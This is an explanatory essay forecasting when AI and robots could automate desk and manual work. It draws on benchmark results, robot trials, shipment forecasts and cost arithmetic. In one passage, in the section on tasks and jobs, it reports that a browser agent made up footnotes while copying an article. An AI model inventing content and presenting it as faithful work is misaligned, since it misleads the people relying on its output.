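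Even a large gap can close quickly where there is a trend. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at rates similar to those for software but started from different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings, which is about two years at the current pace or almost four at the older one. Computer use has since improved considerably. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, at about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

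### Learning on the job

An accountant who has spent a year with a client knows which invoices always arrive late and which figures the finance director will question. Much of that knowledge is never written down, so an AI that starts each assignment from scratch doesn't have it. METR excludes this kind of knowledge from its tests to be fair to both people and AI.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench to test whether models learn from experience. A model plays the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and if it learns from its mistakes, its later games should go better than its early ones. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of such learning. The result predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and one board game is a narrow basis for judging office work, but the weakness matters for any job in which people take months to become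 fully useful.

Longer memory might make up for some of it. A person may read or think through the equivalent of 40,000 tokens (word fragments) a day, or 1.2 million a month. In 2025, models could take in about a million at once. An AI that kept a complete record of its first month could consult it in the second. EBR-bench is a reason for caution, because a record of past games helps only a player who draws the right lessons from it.

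### Tests built from paid work

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted.

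The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural designs and small games. An AI passes a project if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. Today's models are far stronger, so that score doesn't show what they can do. It is still useful for comparison with GDPval, where the best model that autumn matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks. The freelance projects are larger and often combine several kinds of file, and a client won't pay for unfinished work.

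Epoch AI's essay argues that models with high GDPval scores have had little visible effect on the economy because benchmark designers need tasks they can run and grade quickly, so they choose well-defined ones with a clear end. Much of a real job, however, consists of finding out what the task is, getting information from colleagues and noticing that the plan has changed.

### From tasks to jobs

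The essay's author, a researcher at Epoch AI, also tried to get AI to do three pieces of their own work. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but the results were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after two rounds of comments, the author preferred to start again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a publishing system but made up the footnotes. The author gave AI an even chance of becoming able to do each task between late 2027 and early 2029, but expected to keep their job for some years after that.

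When AI takes over one task in a job, the tasks it can't yet do become the limit on automating the rest. If AI learns to prepare better questions for a podcast than the staff do, the staff's contribution becomes the follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasters who define a job by its most obvious task, and predict when AI will manage it, will tend to predict automation too early. Earlier trials used models from the start of 2026, but Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise with current ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

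Unreliability is part of what keeps AI from doing all computer-based work. Suppose a project has ten stages and an AI gets each one right 80% of the time. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the project succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 99% per stage, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A human supervisor who catches mistakes can make the less reliable system useful, but then the job still needs a human.

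Counting tasks can also misrepresent how much of a job AI could take over. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long workers in American occupations spend on each task. By an earlier method, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. Weighting by time lowered the share of work exposed to AI for most occupations but raised it for those already most exposed. It also moved analytical jobs up the exposure ranking and clerical jobs down. If these estimates are right, AI could affect more of an analyst's working day than the usual rankings suggest.

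### What AI completed in autumn 2026

The most detailed evidence about real assignments comes from OpenAI. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Two months later, OpenAI published success rates in a follow-up post of the same name. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

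The two announcements are compatible, because a system can finish some three-day tasks and still fail at half of the three-hour ones. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of less than four hours on this work, at most a tenth of METR's figure. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Programming is supposed to be AI's strongest field, so that failure rate is a reason not to assume that AI can do all the work of any profession.

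OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can also do work outside research, such as filling in online forms and tax returns, updating customer records, formatting legal documents and testing websites. These are a company's claims about its own product, though they are consistent with the improvement on OSWorld. Models can also write large programs when they have an exact standard to meet. In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark, models can work for weeks to rebuild existing software from scratch, and the best model had scored 56% by July. A bookkeeper's data entry or a tester's routine checks are therefore within reach of current systems. A person still has to decide what a client needs or whether a piece of research is worth doing.

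The cost of running AI differs greatly from job to job. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to almost $6 million over 250 working days. A company may be willing to pay that to speed up a leading researcher's work. But most office tasks need far less computation, so the heaviest users' bills are a poor guide to what an AI bookkeeper would cost.

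## What robots can do and why manual work is harder to automate

Robots work well in places arranged for them, such as warehouses, and much less well elsewhere. In September 2026 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robot had succeeded in a little over half of its attempts at three household chores in homes it had never entered. Plumbers and nurses also work with sinks and patients they haven't seen before, so the date of full automation depends heavily on how soon robots can handle unfamiliar situations.

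### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but had great trouble matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and therefore still hard for people. Picking up a cup seems easy because people don't notice how much their brains are doing.

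The observation has held up well. In early 2026, AI could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, but no robot had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture. The evolutionary explanation is less useful for forecasting. It explains why engineers struggled to write rules for skills that nobody can put into words, but today's systems learn from examples, and their main obstacle may be a shortage of them.

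Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At 40,000 tokens a day, a person would need about a million years to read that much. Robots have no comparable store of examples, because few people record how they move their hands. Figure pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning and working, and calls the dataset Index. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that by October it was growing by 35 minutes of footage every second. That is about 2,100 years of footage a year, so reaching a million years at that rate would take almost five centuries. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it is on a path to a hundredfold expansion, which would cut that to about five years. An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, so the comparison only gives an idea of the scale.

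Video also leaves out what hands feel. People turn a key in a stiff lock largely by touch, and film doesn't record how much force they used. Figure's newest robot has fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, but most of the people filming themselves don't wear such sensors, so their videos can't show the robot what its sensors should detect.

Robots also have to be reliable over thousands of repetitions. If a robot handles 1,000 packages an hour and gets 95% of them right, somebody has to deal with 50 mistakes an hour. At 99.9%, there is only one. Mistakes also tend to be harder to undo than in software, where a program can often run again after an error. If a robot drops a plate and breaks it, the plate has to be replaced.

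The remaining obstacle is transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places and tasks that it was not trained on. Robots can work in a factory without much transfer if everything is kept in the same place, but they need much more of it in homes, where people move the furniture and buy new pans.

### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on particular tasks. One well-documented example is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7* how they built it.

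They began with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could already connect pictures with words. To this they added a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces movements. The training data included recordings of people steering robots by remote control, robots' own earlier attempts, video filmed from a person's point of view, and material from the web. For the robot recordings, training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

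log π(a | o, C)

where o is what the robot has just sensed (camera images and the positions of its joints), C is the prompt, a is the series of movements that came next in the recording, and π is the probability the model gives to those movements. The model is therefore learning to imitate.

Imitating every recording equally would teach the model bad habits, so people scored attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The team put these labels in the prompt. When the model is used, the prompt always asks for a 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues trained models on laundry recordings, performance kept improving as they added more labeled data, whereas adding the slower and sloppier recordings without labels could make it worse.

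Suppose someone tells the finished robot to clean the kitchen. It then works in a loop:

1. A language module chooses the next step, such as opening the fridge door.
2. If the operators have switched it on, a separate image model draws what the cameras should see a few seconds from now if the step goes well.
3. π0.7 takes in the instruction, any such picture, the views from up to four cameras over the last few seconds, and the positions of the joints.
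4. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 movement commands, which is one second of motion on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model plans again from fresh images.

Because the model replans at least every half-second or so, it can respond when an object slips. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, and in Figure's Helix 02 system a separate layer does this. Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained that layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Above it, another network reads the cameras and touch sensors and controls every joint, including those in the fingers.

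### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

In Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated the best available robots on 14 tasks in February. They counted only robots that see, decide and act without human control, which excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use.

| Task | Rating | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse items | In production | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
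| Inspect sites underwater | In production | Commercial use over several years |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Real orders, in small zones |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Airport wheelchairs, perhaps on fixed routes |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a person |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
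| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Plugged cables into open ports only |
| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Three to five times slower, with no transfer shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job, never all of it |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had tied the bag |
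| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spilled water on leaves and floor |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single skills, such as frying meat |

Moving around is robots' most advanced ability because small errors rarely matter. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is ten centimetres off. This is why self-driving taxis came before robot cooks.

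Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. To match a person's eight-hour shift in that time, however, a robot can be at most two and a half times slower. One that is four times slower does only as much in 20 hours as a person does in five. Speed matters less in a home, since the owner can go out while the robot works.

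Many of these results come from videos that companies chose to release, and a company can film until an attempt works. Figure's package-sorting video is better evidence than most because it runs for an hour without cuts, but Rivière and Denain knew of no customer using the robot for that job. DYNA Robotics has a stronger record. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels are all much the same shape, though, so this shows that a robot can reliably repeat a simple task but reveals little about how it would handle mixed clothes.

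Even robots working in real buildings may have human help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but needed a remote operator in many unusual situations. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that owners of NEO, a home robot from 1X, can book a remote expert to supervise tasks it hasn't learned.

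### Progress since February

By April, Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 had some abilities that Rivière and Denain had rarely found in robots. The company had never recorded its large UR5e industrial arms folding laundry, yet the model folded shirts with them in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model gripped the cloth from a different angle than in its training data, one that suited the longer arms.

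New tasks were harder. The robot could do short ones it had no recordings of, such as scooping rice into a cooker. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it could load the fryer when a person talked it through the steps. The team then trained a language module on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without a coach. Ai and colleagues report success rates that were often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They add that with such a large dataset it is hard to be sure a task is truly unfamiliar, so the second range may be somewhat too high.

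Figure tested Helix 2.5, released in September, on three household chores in 30 homes around San Francisco. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety. Park (2026) gives the results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. The comparison model had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but not the earlier training on Index.

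| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The robot was better at single actions than these totals suggest. If its success with one toy didn't depend on its success with the others, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 toys means a success rate of about 94% per toy. To clear the room 99 times in 100, it would need a success rate of 99.93% per toy, so it would have to fail about ninety times less often.

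The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places, with a separately adapted version of the model for each chore. The test is therefore good evidence that the robot's skills transfer to new places and objects, but it doesn't show whether they transfer to new tasks. Rivière and Denain thought a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could open up a large consumer market. Helix 2.5 is well short of that, and Figure itself cautions, as Salvador notes, that general humanoid robotics has not been solved.

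Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, found a much lower success rate. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the index's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. The index appeared in the spring, before Helix 2.5, but the rise from 12% success to 56% doesn't measure how much robots improved in between, because Figure chose three chores and trained its robot for each. A buyer who wanted help with whatever came up would probably see a success rate below 56%.

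Independent tests that could settle such questions are scarce. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing robots requires either large simulations or real machines, and that someone has to put everything back after each attempt with a real machine. Some teams that signed up as judges for RoboArena, a public ranking in which volunteers compare pairs of systems, often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

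### Can language models control robots?

If chatbots could control robots well, progress in desk work would carry over directly to manual work. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested this on its own models and its rivals'. When the models moved a simulated robot arm directly, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and several completed none. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

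The researchers made these tests easier by pausing the simulation while the models worked out each move. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds. Slow replies matter less for a robot arm fixed to a bench, because it can wait for its next command.

The language models did far better when they supervised a robot foundation model than when they moved the arm themselves. But their supervision usually made the results slightly or much worse than leaving the robot model alone. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the robot model couldn't do alone. This suggests a division of labour in which a language model plans and a robot model controls the movement. Progress in language models would then help robots decide what to do, but wouldn't by itself make them more dexterous. The scores have probably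 risen since Berman and colleagues published in July, because current models are stronger.

### Will more data be enough?

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expect robots with human-level abilities soon. Both would profit from demand for such robots. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies that current methods will lead to them. So do Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics. Hurst is sceptical even though Agility makes humanoid robots.

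Both sides can accept that today's robots fail too often, but they disagree about whether more data and larger models will enable robots to transfer what they learn to new situations. If so, robots could follow the same path as language models, and the date would depend mainly on money and how quickly companies can collect recordings. Otherwise, someone has to discover a different method first, and nobody can say how long that would take.

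The optimists now have better evidence than they did a year ago. The two models in Figure's test differed only in Index, and the gap between 8% and 56% is far too wide to be luck. Fox reports that performance rose steadily as Figure added more Index data, and that Helix 2.5 needed half as much training on each chore as the previous system needed for comparable behaviour. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data left, but the version without the varied data did much worse on new tasks. Physical Intelligence had found something similar with an earlier model, π0.5. On instructions outside its training data, the robot did as asked 94% of the time, but only 33% when the company left out recordings from stationary robots in many other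 environments.

All of these companies were testing their own products. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that competitors dispute Figure's interpretation and say the robot doesn't really generalise at all. The robot did generalise to new homes and objects some of the time, so that criticism is too strong there, but it is fair for new chores, which Figure didn't test.

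Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of data and performance. How much more data would help depends on how quickly performance improves as data grows. If each doubling of the data cut failures by 30%, a hundredfold increase (about 6.6 doublings) would lower Helix 2.5's failure rate from 44% to about 4%. If each doubling cut failures by only 10%, the same increase would leave the rate at about 22%, and getting to 1% would take 36 doublings, or tens of billions of times as much data as now. Both rates are hypothetical, but either would look like steady improvement on a chart, so a rising curve is not enough to decide who is right.

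There is hardly any evidence yet for the claim about larger models. The experiments on Helix 2.5 and π0.7 varied the training data but not the model size. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models. Larger models take longer to respond, and a robot can't wait long for a response.

In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, so companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong kind of data. One of the best tests of this is a set of challenges designed to be too hard for current robots, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Their designer had expected both to require a sense of force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* quotes him admitting that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. Physical Intelligence's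 robots had no force sensors and learned from more demonstrations instead.

That weakens Brooks's argument but does not refute it. Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success on these challenges at about 52%, and the company did not show that the robots could open other locks. Cameras may be enough for a robot to succeed half the time with a lock it has practised on, but it may still need touch to succeed nearly every time with a new one.

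LeCun thinks robots need to predict how their actions will change the world, which they don't learn by copying recorded movements. Companies have begun to add a form of prediction. For example, π0.7 uses an image model that draws the near future, and this was essential when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had seen in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that some video-generating models are beginning to learn how the physical world works. LeCun might not count these as support for current methods, because he favours models that predict in more abstract terms than pictures. But if prediction is the missing part, the field may not have to start from scratch.

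Evidence so far indicates that training robots on more data helps them apply their skills in new homes and to new objects. It also helps them do some new tasks, when the tasks are short or a person coaches the robot. Nobody has shown that more data makes robots reliable enough for paid work. Chores such as folding towels could plausibly reach that level of reliability within a few years, since robots already succeed at them more often than not and companies are collecting data quickly.

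Skilled trades and care work are much further from being automated. A plumber works by feel in cramped spaces with a poor view, and the closest task in Epoch AI's assessment is connecting cables inside a PC case, which no robot had attempted in full. For nursing, Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in the care of older people. The studies reported benefits for depression and quality of life, as well as safety concerns, but they don't establish that the humanoids now on sale for homes can safely provide personal care. Any forecast date for these jobs therefore assumes that robots will be able to transfer their skills to them, which they have yet to demonstrate.

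## How fast enough robots could be built

Robot makers shipped about 18,500 humanoid robots in 2025 and close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. Replacing the world's manual workers would take at least hundreds of millions of robots, and more likely billions. If production grew 30% to 86% a year after 2030, factories could reach that number between about 2040 and the late 2050s, provided robots had learned to do the work.

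### Where today's robots work

The shipment figures come from the market research firm IDC. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that about 70% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went to ordinary workplaces, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025.

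Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the same six months, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Analysts disagree even more about what the robots are used for. TechNode (2026) reports that over 70% of the 19,100 went to industrial and commercial users, more than twice the share IDC reports. One tally might count robots hired out for shows as "commercial" and the other as "exhibitions". By any of these counts, humanoids are few compared with the more than four million robots already working in industry (Mulgan, *Robots are questions as well as answers*, 2026).

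The humanoid robots now in use mostly carry things. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage crates) at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia. It has also moved about 25,000 at sites belonging to the German parts maker Schaeffler, with roughly 98% operational accuracy. Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total, according to The Robot Report. That is about 32 years of work for one full-time employee, at 2,000 hours a year. Every Digit works in a cage or a separate zone because it can't yet detect people, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*.

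BMW used Figure's older model, the Figure 02, for 11 months at its plant in South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or fewer than 400 per working day. Sellers points out that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into regular production use in factories and supply chains by the end of 2028.

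Tesla has much larger ambitions and has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects the line to take at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week. Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks, and to begin deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Tesla eventually wants to make 10 million a year in Texas, but has not disclosed how many it makes now.

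Most manual work doesn't need a humanoid robot. A self-driving lorry can replace a lorry driver, and an excavator that digs unaided doesn't need a robot in the cab. Gartner thinks wheeled, purpose-built robots will outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. FutureFive Australia, citing IDC's research, reports that wheeled robots with a humanoid upper body already sell to factories and warehouses, where cost matters more than legs. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that production needs dexterity today only because people designed it around workers with hands. A machine with a drill built into its arm, for example, doesn't need to grip one.

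Humanoids make most sense in places that nobody will rebuild for machines, such as homes with stairs. They may also be cheaper than specialised robots if one design can do many jobs and factories make it in huge numbers. But forecasts of humanoid sales leave out other kinds of robots, which will be a large part of the future supply.

### Forecasts for 2030 and mid-century

IDC expects more than 750,000 humanoids to ship in 2030. Its April 2026 forecast was 510,000 (IDC, *From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026), which it raised by about half in September (IT之家, *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*, 2026). To meet the new forecast, shipments would have to slightly more than double every year from the 2025 total.

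Bank of America expects makers to ship 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030, up from 90,000 in 2026. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the bank's growth rate as 86% a year, although the bank's rounded totals work out at about 91%. The 2026 figure looks high. Makers would have to ship about 65,000 in the second half of the year to reach it, and TechNode reports a forecast of only 60,000 for the full year.

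Morgan Stanley predicts more than one billion humanoid robots by 2050 (Shah, 2026, *They're coming for our bodies*). Bank of America predicts three billion by 2060, with 62% of them in homes.

The forecasters have a financial interest in predicting a large market. Investment banks earn fees when robot companies raise money, and IDC sells research to the industry. Agility estimates its potential market in manufacturing and warehousing alone at $1 trillion. Yet it plans to have only about 800 of its newest robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035, according to Dynamo, a venture capital firm that analysed the company's filing. That implies growth of at most 29% a year between 2030 and 2035.

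### How long it would take to build a billion

Suppose makers ship S robots in 2030 and shipments grow by a fraction g each year. If no robot is ever scrapped, total output n years after the start of 2030 is

S × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g

If S is 1.2 million and g is 0.86, the total passes one billion after 10.6 years, in 2040. If g is 0.30, it does so after just over 21 years, in 2051. Starting from IDC's 750,000 instead delays either date by less than two years, so the date depends far more on the growth rate than on which 2030 forecast is right.

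Bank of America's long-term forecast implies much slower growth than 86% a year. If 1.2 million robots ship in 2030, shipments would need to grow by about 23% a year to reach a total of three billion robots by the end of 2060, or somewhat more if many wear out. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion by 2050 would require growth of about 30% a year. The 2040 date depends on a four-year boom continuing for another decade, which neither bank predicts.

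If two billion people do manual work, about 570 million robots working at human speed could replace them. The two billion is an assumption. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, but there is no agreed count of how many do manual work, partly because so many jobs mix manual and desk tasks. Fewer robots than people would be needed because a robot that runs 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, 3.5 times as many as a person who works about 40. But in early 2026 robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and at those speeds more robots would be needed.

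| Robot's speed | Robots needed | Date at 86% growth | Date at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 570 million | 2039 | 2048 |
| Three times slower | 1.7 billion | 2041 | 2053 |
| Ten times slower | 5.7 billion | 2043 | 2057 |

Some jobs can't use the extra hours. Restaurants need waiters at mealtimes, so a robot waiter would stand idle for most of the night. If robots worked at a third of human speed and only for the hours people work, the number needed would rise to six billion. Specialised machines would reduce that number. For example, a self-driving combine harvester does the work of many farm labourers.

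Robots also wear out. If each lasts five years and shipments grow 30% a year, about 73% of all the robots ever built are still working, which delays the dates by a little over a year. If each lasts only one year, the delay is more than five years. According to Lambert, Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

### What could hold production back

At 86% growth, factories would have to make about 600 million robots in 2040 alone. Tesla designed its Fremont line to make a million a year, so this would take about 600 such lines. The world has about 1.5 billion cars, and those were built over many years. Growth usually slows long before an industry reaches such a size.

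Parts may run short before factory space does. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and 易 reports that the slowest supplier limits how fast the whole robot can be built. The hardest parts to get right are in the hand, where the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Tesla's engineers also still worry about the reliability of their custom gears.

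Each robot joint needs an actuator, a unit that usually combines a motor, gears and sensors. Small, powerful motors depend on magnets made from rare-earth metals, and IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) finds that American makers still rely on China for these metals, motors, actuators and batteries. IDC does not expect American makers to reach large-scale production until the end of 2028. Its *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) adds that companies moving production closer to home will mostly move final assembly and keep buying components abroad. Chinese makers, which built about 95% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026, are less exposed to this problem.

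Batteries are probably a smaller obstacle, because a humanoid robot needs a much smaller battery than an electric car, and car makers have already created a large battery supply industry.

Factories can also run below capacity. Agility built its plant in Oregon to make 10,000 robots a year, but New Market Pitch puts its output at eight per shift, or about 2,000 a year if it runs one shift each working day. A lack of orders limits output as much as a lack of capacity does. The company had sales of only $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

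If each of a billion robots needed ten hours of a technician's time a year, repairs would occupy five million people full-time. That is a large new workforce, but it is small compared with the two billion jobs in question, and robots might eventually do much of the repair work.

### What a robot costs per hour

An employer comparing a robot with a worker needs to know the cost of getting the same work done:

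cost = (yearly cost of the robot ÷ hours it works in a year) × robot hours needed to do one hour of a person's work

Black (2026) reports in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that, under Agility's latest contracts, customers will pay $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or $100,000 per robot per year.

| Hours worked per year | Cost if as fast as a person | Cost if half as fast |
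|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $50 | $100 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $25 | $50 |
| 7,000 (nearly all the time) | $14 | $29 |

A robot on these terms costs less than a $30-an-hour worker for the same work if it works two shifts at more than about 83% of human speed, but it can hardly compete on a single shift. The price excludes what the employer pays staff to supervise the robot, and companies in Agility's trial programme pay about $500,000 to test Digit.

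Agility has limited room to lower its fee. Black notes that a year's fee is less than the $125,000 spent on materials for the previous version of Digit, and calls this a mismatch. But under a three-year contract, the fees would cover those materials in the first 15 months. Dynamo estimates that the hardware for the 1,000 robots would cost $150 million, not including deployment. The contract could therefore make money, but not easily.

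Cheaper robots are already on sale. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier (Koetsier 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). That average includes small teaching and entertainment robots that could not carry Digit's loads, such as Unitree's child-sized G1, which sells for around $13,500. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. Western pilot models cost $90,000–100,000 to produce.

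Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the robot works at human speed, takes no breaks and needs no upkeep. If the robot is three times slower and runs 20 hours a day, it replaces $200 of labour a day and pays for itself in five months, which most employers would still accept. If it replaces a worker who costs $3 an hour, it needs more than four years to pay for itself and might wear out first. Many of the world's manual workers earn roughly that little, so robots could become cheaper than human labour in rich countries long before they do everywhere.

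### Robots that build robots

All these dates assume that output grows at a fixed rate, but robots could raise that rate by working in the factories, mines and power stations that robot production depends on. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, made this case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Eventually, they argue, nanotechnology (machines that build things at a molecular scale) might copy itself in days or weeks.

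Binder reaches a similar doubling time by a different method, which relies on no new technology beyond AI that can do people's cognitive work. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. In a simplified form, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate g at which

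x = Ax + dKx + gKx

where x is the list of what each industry produces, A is the materials needed per unit of output, K is the equipment and buildings needed per unit, and d is the share of these that wears out each year. Everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or new capacity. Robots and chips are part of K, because they take the place of workers.

Binder finds that, with American production methods from 2017, an automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, since they make up a small fraction of total output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and nobody would be available to staff extra factories. Even if people consumed half its output, the automated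 economy would double every 20 months.

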